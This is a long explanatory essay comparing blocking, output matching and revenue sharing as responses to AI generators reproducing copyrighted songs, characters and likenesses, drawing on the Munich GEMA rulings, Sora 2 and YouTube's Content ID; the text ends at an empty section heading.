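# Automated matching and revenue sharing as an alternative to blocking AI-generated outputs

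## What generated copies are and what a service can do about them

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, usually a sentence or two typed by the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT produces text, and Suno, from a US company of the same name, produces finished songs with singing. Companies build these models from very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright, and the models occasionally produce something very close to one of those works.

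Services usually guard against generated copies by declining the request, or by checking the result and withholding it. They could instead let the result through, identify whose work it uses and pay them. Both matching and payment are established practices. YouTube compares uploaded videos with material that rights holders have supplied and can pass them the advertising money. A rights holder is whoever controls the copyright, which in music is often a label or publisher rather than the songwriter. Radio stations have long paid for music through collecting societies, which license many owners' works together and divide the income.

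### How a model comes to contain a song

The Munich regional court found in a copyright case against Suno that the company's training collection held millions of complete recordings (LG München I, 2026). Suno paired the recordings with details such as title, genre and lyrics, then converted everything into tokens, which are small units made of numbers. An audio token typically covers 10 to 50 milliseconds and records features such as loudness and timbre. Text models convert words or parts of words into tokens in the same way.

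The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this billions of times. (Suno's system also contains a diffusion model. During its training, the software adds noise to a recording, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that it can subtract it.) After training, the token model writes or composes by making the same kind of prediction, with no correct answer to check against. It adds one token at a time, choosing each partly at random from the likely ones.

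Most of what a model keeps from training is general, such as which words go together or what a disco bass line does. The model is too small to hold much else. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English case about an image generator, the judge noted that the training images came to about 220 terabytes and the finished model to 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing's comparison of recent rulings, quotes these figures from the judgment.

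In exceptional cases, a model memorises a training work, meaning that it stores the work so that it can reproduce it in whole or in part. This happens because the model is trained to predict the next word. In ordinary German, thousands of nouns can follow "durch die", so a good prediction gives each of them a small probability. In the German pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", however, the word after "Atemlos durch die" is nearly always "Nacht". If the lyric occurs hundreds of times in the training data, the model learns to give "Nacht" almost all the probability, and the same happens with the words and lines that follow. Small differences in certainty matter a great deal because the probabilities of successive words multiply. A model that gives each correct word of a 25-word chorus a probability of 0.99 will produce the whole chorus in about 78 of 100 attempts. At 0.5 per word, it would do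 so about once in 34 million attempts.

Repetition in the training data is therefore the main suspected cause of memorised output. LG München I's earlier judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), gives the example of a sequence that appears on many public websites and so enters the training data more than once. Song lyrics fit that description closely. Long books fit it less well, at least on the evidence in *Kadrey v Meta*, a US case of 2025. An expert who tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's models never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks, although Meta had also trained the models not to repeat such text. The Munich judges noted that researchers had found no complete way to prevent memorised output, so a service has to decide what to do when it appears.

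### Near-copy, imitation of style, blended output

In the Suno case, employees and lawyers of GEMA, the German collecting society for music, prompted the generator with the lyrics of "Daddy Cool", its title, and the style "70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk". They specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno's system supplied those, and the court forbade the company to reproduce or publish the result, treating it as a reworking of the song. The result is a near-copy, meaning an output close enough to one identifiable work that a person would recognise that work in it. It is harder to say how often near-copies occur, because GEMA entered the "Daddy Cool" prompt 14 times and the one for "Atemlos" 176 times, then chose the recording of each song that showed the copying most plainly. GEMA argued that the other recordings infringed too.

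Now suppose another user keeps the style line and writes new lyrics about a lost umbrella. The result is a song with a disco beat, strings and a deep male voice that half speaks the chorus. It is an imitation of style, because anyone who knows Boney M., the 1970s group that recorded "Daddy Cool", will hear the resemblance, yet nobody could name a song it copies. A third user asks for quiet guitar music to put under a cooking video. The result is a blended output, because thousands of recordings have shaped it and a listener recognises none of them, nor any particular artist.

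Copyright usually applies only to near-copies. European courts ask whether original elements of the work, meaning those that reflect its author's free creative choices, are recognisable in the other item. A short passage can be enough. In the 2025 judgment, LG München I treated a 25-word chorus and four lines totalling 15 words as protected. The models had surrounded both with invented text, but the court still found infringement.

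Style falls outside because copyright protects a particular expression and leaves ideas, methods and manners free for everyone. The reason is practical. Every songwriter learns by absorbing how other people's songs go, and an owner of disco could charge or silence everyone who came afterwards. The Munich judges drew the same line for machines: a model may take over information about vocabulary, range of expression and habits of repetition, and it goes too far when it takes over the text. The line can blur. In 2018 a US appeals court upheld a verdict that the song "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and a dissenting judge objected that the majority had allowed his family to copyright a musical style. Separate laws on voice and likeness may also apply when an output sounds like a particular singer. Still, for most imitations and nearly all blended outputs, the law on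 outputs gives nobody a claim. (Whether companies need permission to train on the works at all is another dispute, on which US courts have begun to rule.)

### Four responses and two kinds of rule

A service whose output may use someone's work has four broad choices. It can refuse to release the output. It can let the output through, match it to a work and pay that work's owner. It can pay into a pool that covers everybody, without trying to match outputs to works. Or it can let the output through and pay nothing.

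*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers and economists the standard vocabulary for comparing such choices. It separates who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, nobody may take the thing without the holder's consent, so the holder can set a price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it but must then pay a sum set by a court, an agency or a statute. A property rule protects a house against a neighbour who wants it, but a government that needs the land for a road can take it and pay compensation, which is close to a liability rule.

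Their argument for liability rules rests on the difficulty of bargaining. If a town wants a park on land that a thousand people own in small plots, each owner can hold out for a larger share, and the sale may fail even though everyone would have gained from it. A generator that draws on millions of recordings looks like an extreme version of this problem. The drawback of a liability rule is that an outsider sets the value. The official sum may be too low, and an owner who would never have sold, such as a songwriter who objects to a political campaign using a song, loses the power to refuse.

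Refusing an output follows the property rule, because the service withholds it until the owner agrees. Paying the matched owner is a liability rule if owners cannot object. If they can, payment rests on their consent, as under a property rule. YouTube's Content ID, for example, lets rights holders choose between blocking a video and taking its revenue, so they consent in advance and software applies their choice in bulk. A pooled licence, which covers a whole catalogue at one price, also rests on the consent of the owners who joined, but that consent is weaker because a member cannot normally bargain over a single use. A levy is a liability rule, because the law imposes a charge on a product or service and distributes the money to rights holders without asking them. Letting the output through unpaid falls under neither rule, because the user holds the right and the owner has nothing to protect.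 This is already the normal position for style.

### GEMA v OpenAI

German judges applied a property rule to memorised text in a case that GEMA brought against two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics, among them "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, in German, for the text of a song by its title, or for its chorus and then its first verse, without web search. For five songs the chatbot returned large parts of the lyric. For the other four it gave a chorus or some lines of verse practically word for word and made up the rest. The prompts were simple, though some went through custom versions of the chatbot that the lawyers had set up as experts who know every lyric.

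On 11 November 2025 the court found two infringements, one in the outputs and one inside the models. On the second, OpenAI argued that its parameters reflect patterns from the entire training set and hold no particular text. The judges replied that the details of memorisation do not matter as long as the lyric can be extracted. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the sound but is still a copy, and to a kind of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this covers assembling a training set but held that it does not cover a model that keeps the work.

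The English judge in *Getty* had reached the opposite result a week earlier, finding that the image model had never contained a copy. Taylor Wessing attributes most of the difference to proof, since Getty had not shown that the model memorised any picture, and that seems right.

OpenAI also argued that the user makes the copy by writing the prompt. It showed that a chain of thirteen small puzzle questions could get the chatbot to produce lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", another of the nine songs. The judges considered this very different from asking for a song by name. They held OpenAI responsible for what simple prompts brought out because it had chosen the training data, run the training and designed the models. They left open whether responsibility might pass to a user who provokes a copy.

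The remedies matter most for the choice between blocking and paying. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, to disclose how far it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages still to be determined. German law lets an infringer pay compensation instead of obeying such an order if it acted without intent or negligence and obeying would cause it disproportionate harm. The judges refused to apply this provision because they found that OpenAI had been at least negligent, since researchers had published evidence of memorisation in its models in 2021. The company could escape the order by taking a licence, which requires consent. The judges noted that a proposed exception permitting this kind of training in return for payment is not law.

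If the memorised lyric is itself an unlawful copy, a scheme that deals only with outputs does not solve that problem. Filtering the chatbot's answers leaves the copy in the model, and paying for each answer does not make the copy lawful unless the payment also buys permission for the model.

The ruling is not final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's note from August, describes it as under appeal, and Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a case tracker, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Munich judges declined to send the question to the EU's Court of Justice, pointing to a Hungarian case already before it, *Like Company v Google* (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). That case may not help, because on 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar,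 an advocate general whose opinions advise the court without binding it, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training. His reason was that nothing showed Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Abogado General Szpunar*).

### Where the views divide

Some people would block outputs unless the owner agrees, some would match outputs and share the revenue, some prefer pools or levies, and some would filter out near-copies and pay nothing for other outputs. Even if they agreed on everything in the Munich judgment, they could still favor different approaches because they expect different answers to four questions of fact.

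Sharing revenue at scale means letting software make millions of ownership claims, so the outcome depends on how often the software is wrong and who has to correct its mistakes. Blocking, matching and filtering all depend on whether a service can detect near-copies reliably, and a generated song that keeps a melody but changes the singer, key and tempo is harder to detect than an uploaded recording. If it is possible to measure how much each training work contributed to a blended output, payment could reach well beyond near-copies. Otherwise, a pool has to divide its money by some other formula. Even a scheme that matches perfectly and pays promptly might not keep people creating, because most of its income could go to the owners of old catalogues while people writing new songs find fewer buyers.

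## The case for blocking unless the owner agrees

Supporters of blocking by default think a service should withhold any output that uses a protected work, character, voice or face until whoever controls it agrees. In the United States, film studios, talent agencies, the actors' and musicians' unions and many individual artists hold this view. Most of them are willing to license. Local 802 AFM, the New York musicians' union, published the terms sought by a campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation. Under those terms, a licence would pay for specific uses and permit no others, and creators could keep their work out of AI training altogether. More than 1,000 artists, authors and organisations backed the campaign, according to IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026). Record labels took much the same position when they sued the music generators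 Suno and Udio, though some have since settled and granted licences.

### Sora 2 and the opt-out

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates short video clips with sound from typed descriptions, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the clips. Users were supposed to have permission before putting a real person in a video, and people could give it by uploading footage of themselves for others to reuse. But Sora would generate copyrighted characters without permission unless the owner had opted out. Within days, Cartoon Brew reported, clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* had filled the app, even though it was open only to invited users.

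Owners could not use OpenAI's opt-out form to protect a whole catalogue, according to Barkin in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*. Each request had to name a specific character or flag a specific video. A studio with a legal department can manage that work. OpenAI had told the large agencies and studios about its policy, but Barkin worried that smaller creators might never hear of it.

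SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, objected to making opt-out the default. "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent," its leaders wrote in a memo that TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model* quotes at length. The objection seems right for small and large owners alike, because most owners will never learn that a particular generator exists, and an opt-out rule treats their silence as consent.

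 The default therefore settles most cases before anyone has bargained.

Charles Rivkin, who heads the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, wrote in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement on Sora. OpenAI could see every prompt and every video, whereas a studio could see only the public posts its staff happened to find. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

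An opt-in default has the opposite problem, because it blocks material that nobody wants blocked. Some silent owners would have agreed, and some works have no traceable owner. Supporters can reply that publishers and broadcasters already work under this constraint.

OpenAI gave way three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners control over how Sora used their characters, "including not at all", and a share of the revenue for those who wanted their characters in users' videos. He wrote that many owners were excited about what he called interactive fan fiction, and that the payment formula would take some trial and error but OpenAI would start very soon. By 20 October the company had also said it would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down clips that broke the new rules.

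After the reversal, Sora's policy was to block by default and share revenue with owners who agreed. Few supporters of blocking object to that combination, but they do object to a service that shares revenue without asking owners first.

### The power to refuse and the price

The economic argument for requiring the owner's agreement is that it lets the owner bargain over the price. Suppose a studio expects fan videos of one character to cost it $100,000 a year in lost licensing and damage to the character, and the generator's operator expects to earn $150,000 from them. If the studio can refuse, it will accept no less than $100,000 and the operator will pay no more than $150,000, so they can agree on a price in between that leaves both better off. If the law instead gives the studio a fixed 20% of revenue, the studio receives $30,000 and ends up $70,000 worse off.

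A higher fixed share, of two thirds or more, would cover the studio's losses in that case. But whoever sets the share would need to know those losses, which the studio knows best and has reason to exaggerate. If the operator would instead earn only $60,000, the videos destroy more value than they create, and even the whole $60,000 would leave the studio $40,000 short. A studio with the right to refuse would block these videos, but under a fixed share they go ahead.

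In December 2025 Disney announced a negotiated three-year licence for Sora, covering more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters but no actor's likeness or voice. Disney was also to stream a selection of the fan videos on its own service. Under a flat revenue share, Disney could not have chosen which characters to offer.

The agreement is less informative about price. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as well as license its characters to the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licence fee. These terms make it hard to estimate what a buyer that was not also raising capital would pay to license Mickey Mouse.

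Bargaining power also depends on how much the buyer wants what the owner has. OpenAI wanted Disney's characters enough to negotiate over them. It had much less reason to negotiate with an illustrator whose work a few hundred people might ask for, so refusing may only keep her work out of the outputs without earning her a fee. The reply that IPWatchdog published argues that anyone who cares about independent creators should look for ways to level the playing field and make room for deals. That is a fair answer to people who would give AI companies free use, but it does not explain how an illustrator would get a deal.

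### What became of the share and the licence

OpenAI seems never to have started the promised revenue share. On 30 October 2025 it began selling ten extra videos for $4 to users who had used up their 30 free videos for the day. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable". Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* reported that he still described payment to owners as a future possibility, in which they might charge extra for the use of a beloved character.

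Sora also had little revenue to share. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app had earned about $1.4 million from in-app purchases by the end of January 2026, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. If OpenAI had given away half of that, the owners of all the characters on the service would have divided about $700,000.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Its deal with Disney ended too, and no money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that the two companies had not finalised the agreement. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which other companies' software used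 to access the model. That notice covers exports, deletion and refunds for users but does not mention payments to rights holders.

OpenAI said it closed the app to free computing power and staff for other products. Industry observers also pointed to unresolved copyright problems, but the cost of generating video looks like a sufficient reason. The episode cannot show whether revenue sharing works, because OpenAI closed the app before sharing any revenue. It does show that blocking by default did not stop a very large owner from negotiating within about ten weeks.

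Disney has since licensed its work elsewhere, agreeing in August 2026 to let TikTok's creators use hundreds of its films and shows (毕, 2026, *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”*). Sora may also return. In October OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt the model for professional film-makers in exchange for shares in the company, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, a technology news site. The start-up's founders include Peebles and the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights (its trained parameters).

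### Injuries a royalty does not repair

Sora users made videos of the late comedian Robin Williams talking on a park bench. His daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending them to her and wrote that they were making "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings". Other users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. giving his "I Have a Dream" speech with the words changed, and OpenAI agreed to remove fake videos of him after his estate complained that they were disrespectful.

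A share of the revenue would be an odd remedy for Zelda Williams, because revenue rises with views and the most widely shared insult would earn her the most. Courts do award money for injuries such as ruined reputations and lost limbs, but they do so after the harm because they cannot undo it, and nobody treats damages as permission to injure someone.

The case for requiring consent is strongest for a living person's face and voice. When ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign said that unauthorised voice clones and deepfakes of actors violated "the most basic aspects of personal autonomy" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*). This objection concerns control over one's own person, so paying a fair price does not resolve it.

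Copyright does not protect a face or a voice, so performers rely on other laws. California requires a performer's consent for a digital replica. The NO FAKES bill, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right against unauthorised replicas of a person's voice or likeness in recordings and audiovisual works. Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, said it would give people "the power to say NO", and OpenAI has since joined the union in supporting such a law. In music, the songwriter Jason Isbell is leading a class action against Suno that makes no copyright claim. It relies on the right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's identity) and an Illinois law on biometric data, and The Chicks and 15 others joined it in November 2026, according to *Creative & media* from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI.

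Payment schemes that match outputs to copyrighted works have trouble handling people's rights in their faces and voices. If a generated clip resembles a scene from *Breaking Bad*, the match identifies the company that owns the series. The actor Bryan Cranston, whose face is in the clip, holds a different right and may want a different outcome. A scheme could register faces and voices as well as works, but it would then have to ask each person's permission, as under an opt-in rule.

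Ugly uses of characters make a weaker case for blocking. One Sora video showed SpongeBob preparing illegal drugs, and the studio that owns him has good reason to object. When Disney set up its Princesses product line, it decided that the princesses must never look at one another. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* cites this rule to show how badly free use by fans suited the company. Film-makers also disliked the idea of Disney allowing their creations in fan videos without their permission, and some people at the company feared that good directors would stay away. These harms are real but largely commercial, and a company can put a price on them or license a character on conditions. Altman's offer to let owners specify permitted uses was aimed at this kind of harm.

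### A paid copy still competes

Barkin argues that videos with copyrighted characters, scenes or storylines could serve as alternatives to the originals. US judges weigh that kind of substitution when they decide whether a use is fair. Payment makes up for the owner's loss only if it is as large as the loss. If someone plays a generated near-copy of "Daddy Cool" instead of the record, and the owner gets half of what the record would have earned, the owner loses the other half.

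How much substitution matters depends on the medium. A near-copy of a song serves the same purpose as the original, but a few seconds of SpongeBob do not replace an episode. Altman also noted that users were making many videos for very small audiences. AI-generated videos could more plausibly replace official clips or merchandise, though Barkin does not measure this effect.

The Human Artistry Campaign accuses AI companies of taking creators' work in order to replace them, but most AI output that could replace them copies no identifiable work. A service could block every near-copy and still fill the market with cheap new songs and films. Only keeping works out of training would address that competition, which helps explain why the campaign asks for a right to withhold them.

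### How a service refuses, and what it gets wrong

Prompt filters use the least compute of any blocking method because they check a request before the model runs, so refusing it takes almost none. A simple filter looks for names on a list, and a more elaborate one uses a second model to detect requests for protected characters or real people. But a filter checks only the prompt's words, and a prompt can describe a character without naming it.

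An output filter checks the finished result. For text, it can look for long runs of words that also occur in a reference copy that the owner has supplied. For video, it can compare frames with reference pictures of a character. This catches copies that the user never asked for by name, but the service has already paid to generate them, and the filter can protect only the works it has references for.

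Developers can also leave a work out of the training data, so that the model never memorises it. Of the three methods, only this one addresses the Munich court's objection that a memorised lyric is itself a copy inside the model. But deleting a studio's films does not remove the character from the data, because the character also appears in fan art, reviews and photographs of toys. An owner who later agrees to a licence must also wait for further training, whereas the service can change a filter quickly.

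Any filter will block some lawful requests (false positives) and let some real copies through (false negatives). Making it stricter reduces the second error but increases the first. Because near-copies are a small part of what people ask for, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be lawful. Suppose users send a million requests a day, one in a hundred would produce a near-copy, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of everything else. It lets through 500 near-copies and refuses 19,800 lawful requests, which are about two thirds of all the requests it blocks.

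Some of those refusals would be hard to avoid however accurate the software was. Barkin notes that parody has a stronger claim to fair use in the United States, but software that recognises SpongeBob perfectly still cannot determine whether a parody of him is lawful.

The examples from Sora clearly show that copies got through, but not how often. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated footage of Cranston during the invitation-only launch, although OpenAI already required performers to opt in. Altman warned that some generations would get through that should not, and Rivkin wrote that infringing videos had "proliferated", but neither gave a figure. For text, refusal alone may not explain the fifty-word maximum in *Kadrey*, because Meta's models may have memorised little of the books. The maximum also does not measure how many harmless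 requests the models declined because of Meta's training against repetition.

The harm to users from blocking is just as hard to isolate. Sora's popularity fell as OpenAI added protections, and Appfigures estimated that downloads dropped 32% in December and another 45% in January. But according to TheWrap, the excitement faded before the protections took hold. A novelty app can also lose users for reasons unrelated to filters.

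### Where payment cannot replace refusal

Revenue sharing can replace blocking when the service can identify whoever is harmed and they might accept money. A studio with a popular character usually meets both conditions. The service can identify a living performer, but only the performer can say whether they would accept money. If the person is dead, the service can find an estate, but the estate and the family may want different things, and only one of them may have a legal claim.

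Many harmful outputs fail both conditions. A cloned voice that persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings harms the pensioner, who owns no rights in the voice. Fake footage of a riot harms whoever believes it. Drescher made a similar point about the NO FAKES bill, saying that deepfakes could ruin a high school student's life as easily as a public figure's. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covered civil society criticism that people had no redress for harms that were still "reverberating".

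Matching would make no difference to these people. If a video of a fake riot has a hit song in the background, the software finds the song, the service pays its owner, and the video stays up. A service that adopted revenue sharing would still need filters for deception, sexual images of real people and dangerous instructions, and would have to run them before paying anyone. Otherwise the song's owner would earn money from the video and have a reason to leave it up.

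## The case for matching outputs and sharing the revenue

Most generated copies don't deceive or insult anyone. For example, someone might want "Daddy Cool" with new words for a friend's fiftieth birthday, which a generator can make in under a minute. If the service refuses, the friend gets no song, the service disappoints a paying customer, and the owners of "Daddy Cool" earn nothing, because hardly anyone would negotiate a licence for a birthday joke. If the service allows the song and pays the owners, all of them are better off, provided the song does not replace a sale.

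Supporters of matching want generators to treat matched outputs the way YouTube's Content ID, introduced in 2007, treats uploaded videos. Robert Kyncl, formerly YouTube's chief business officer, heads Warner Music Group, which signed licensing deals with the music generators Suno and Udio in November 2025. In a staff note obtained by Axios (*Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026), he called licensing the "most effective lever" Warner has for protecting its artists and songwriters.

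### What owners choose, and what they might earn

On YouTube, copyright owners who can choose between blocking a video and earning money from it mostly take the money. "Monetize" is the most common policy for music claims, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, and YouTube has told users that owners of all kinds usually track or monetize videos instead of blocking them. Owners could block the videos for free, so they evidently think the videos are worth more to them online.

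This evidence is weaker for generated songs. A wedding video that uses "Atemlos" as background music may remind people to play the song, but people could play a generated near-copy instead of the original. The evidence also leaves out most individual artists who object to copying on principle, because YouTube gives Content ID only to owners of substantial catalogues.

Revenue sharing also gives rights holders recurring income that can grow with the service, whereas a court award is paid once. Suno had more than 2 million paid subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If rights holders received, for illustration, 30% of that revenue, they would divide $90 million a year, or $180 million if Suno's revenue doubled.

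A single owner might still do better in court. Round Hill Music, a publisher that sued Suno in August 2026, says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). At $1 billion, this one publisher would receive as much as eleven years of the hypothetical $90 million, but it could also lose the case. Sharing revenue is risky too, because the payments end when the service does, and the Sora app lasted about seven months.

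Refusing prompts also denies customers something they want. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said in May 2026 that more than 90% of its users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or a favourite song (interview in Music Business Worldwide, *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*). He has a reason to emphasise this demand because he is building a product around it, and his figure combines requests for imitations of style with requests for near-copies. But if he is even roughly right, a service that refuses every prompt naming an artist or a song would refuse something most of its users want.

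### Content ID, step by step

YouTube gives access to its matching system only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that its users often upload. An accepted owner supplies a reference file, which is a copy of the recording or film, and chooses what should happen when an upload matches it. YouTube's software turns the file into a fingerprint, a short numerical summary that it can compare with other material much faster than it could compare the files themselves.

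The software compares each uploaded video with the stored fingerprints, and a match to part of a reference file is enough. For music, it first searches for the same recording, which is easier to match because both copies come from one original. A recording match also identifies the song, since owners register which composition each recording contains. If it finds no matching recording, the software can search for the same melody, which detects cover versions by other singers.

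The match automatically produces a claim, and YouTube applies the policy that the owner chose in advance. The owner can block the video, monetise it by running advertisements, or track it by leaving it up and collecting its viewing statistics. The policy can vary by country, so the same video may earn money for a label in France while viewers in Japan cannot see it. A video can also attract several claims if it uses several songs or if different companies own the same song in different countries.

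When a video receives a copyright claim, YouTube emails the uploader, who can see who made the claim and which part of the video it covers. Uploaders who accept the claim can leave it in place, or clear it by muting the song, cutting the segment or replacing the song with music from YouTube's library. Members of YouTube's Partner Program, which pays creators a share of advertising revenue, can sometimes split the video's revenue with the music publisher.

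Uploaders who think the claim is wrong can dispute it. YouTube does not mediate, so the dispute goes to the company that made the claim, which can release it, insist on it, or ask YouTube to remove the video. A valid removal request puts a copyright strike, a formal penalty, on the uploader's account. YouTube makes copyright owners responsible for avoiding wrong claims.

YouTube holds a video's revenue during a dispute and pays whoever wins. It does the same when two companies claim to own the same piece of music, according to *How does YouTube Content ID and Rights Ownership work?*, a guide from TuneCore, which distributes recordings for independent musicians. For other material, neither party earns anything until they settle who owns it.

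Even YouTube doesn't always let claimed videos through. It blocks any Short (a vertical video) between one and three minutes long that has an active claim, whatever policy the copyright owner chose, so owners can't earn money from these videos even if they want to.

### The same steps inside a generator

A generator could check a song for matches when it makes it or leave the check to the platforms where users later publish it. Checking during generation gives the service more information, because it has the prompt and any audio the user supplied as well as the finished song. GEMA's team obtained its copies of "Daddy Cool" by entering the lyrics, so comparing the prompt with a lyrics database could have identified the song before the model generated any audio. Suno now screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use, according to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026).

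The drawback is that the service would check, and perhaps pay for, many songs that nobody plays more than once. Soon after its launch in April 2024, Udio was producing about ten songs a second, or some 864,000 a day, and Suno makes two versions for every request.

Checking at distribution focuses the effort on songs that somebody thought worth publishing. YouTube already scans uploads, so the owner of a copied melody could claim a generated song just as it claims a cover version. But the generator would then pay nothing for the copies that users make and keep, even though it has earned subscription revenue from them. Watermarks hidden in the sound could link the two checks by letting a platform identify which service made a song. Suno announced such watermarks in August 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable*).

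Matching also requires reference files. A label that licenses its catalogue for training already supplies recordings that the service can fingerprint. Owners who have not licensed their music are harder to cover. Suno's current models contain no data from Universal or Sony, according to its chief product officer, Jack Brody, but a user can still try to bring in a Universal song by uploading it or typing its lyrics. To recognise the song, Suno would need reference material from Universal, which is suing it, or from a third party that already holds fingerprints. Songwriters with small catalogues would need a distributor to register their work, or they would earn nothing when a generator copied it.

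The owner's policy carries over fairly easily. If an owner chose to block, the service would withhold the song and presumably refund the user's credit. Tracking might be worth more than it is on YouTube, because it would tell owners how often people ask for their work. Sony is trying to find that out through the courts. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that a New York judge has ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December 2026, and that the two companies hired a neutral statistician to help them make the sample representative.

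A generator could warn its users earlier than YouTube warns uploaders. Before a user saves a song, the service could show that the chorus resembles a particular older song and offer to rewrite it. Suno's models can already change one section without changing the rest.

Disputes are the part of the process that carries over worst from video platforms to AI generators. An uploader usually knows where the music in a video came from and may be able to produce a licence, but a generator's user knows only the prompt. If the software reports a match, the user cannot tell whether the model memorised the older song or produced a common phrase independently. The service could find out more easily because it knows what it trained on, but it would have to investigate over a payment of about a cent.

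### A 20-second match in a five-cent song

Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month for 200 songs, so each song costs 5 cents. The service sets aside 30% of that, or 1.5 cents, for rights holders. One of the songs lasts three minutes and contains a 20-second near-copy of someone else's chorus.

The service could pay the matched owner the whole 1.5 cents. YouTube's system works roughly like this, since an owner who monetises a video earns from the advertisements on the whole video even if only a segment matches. The rule is simple, and the chorus may well be why anyone wanted the song. But it pays as much for 20 seconds as for a complete copy, and the service needs another rule when one song matches works with different owners.

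Alternatively, the service could pay by duration. The match takes up 20 of 180 seconds, or one ninth of the song, so its owner receives about 0.17 cents. That avoids overpaying for a short passage, but nobody has a claim to the remaining 1.33 cents, so the service has to keep it or find another use for it. Paying by duration also gives a famous hook the same rate per second as a fade-out.

Most songs would match nothing. If two of the subscriber's 200 songs contained a match, owners would receive 3 cents of the $10 under the first rule and a third of a cent under the second. A promise of 30% is therefore worth very little to rights holders if it applies only to matched songs, so a company with a large catalogue has a strong reason to demand a share of all subscriptions instead.

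Neither rule accounts for how often people play the song. By common estimates, a stream on a service such as Spotify pays rights holders 0.3 to 0.5 cents, so 1.5 cents is worth three to five streams. If the subscriber plays the near-copy fifty times instead of the original, the owner loses at least ten times the 1.5 cents the service paid. Payment for each song made suits the birthday joke, but a copy that people keep listening to should also earn the owner a payment for each play.

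Small sums help the case for matching partly because of the cost of handling permission requests. An employee paid $30 an hour who spends one minute considering a request costs the owner 50 cents, more than thirty times what the song would bring in. For uses this small, the realistic choice is between a standing policy and no deal.

Mistakes also harm users much less when a service pays owners instead of blocking outputs. In the earlier example of a filter handling a million requests a day, the software correctly flagged 9,500 near-copies and wrongly flagged 19,800 lawful songs. Blocking would deny users all 19,800 lawful songs, while a service that pays would deliver them but send $297 to the wrong owners, alongside $142.50 to the right ones. Two thirds of the money would therefore go to the wrong people, and nobody would have much reason to contest a payment of 1.5 cents.

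### The licensed music services

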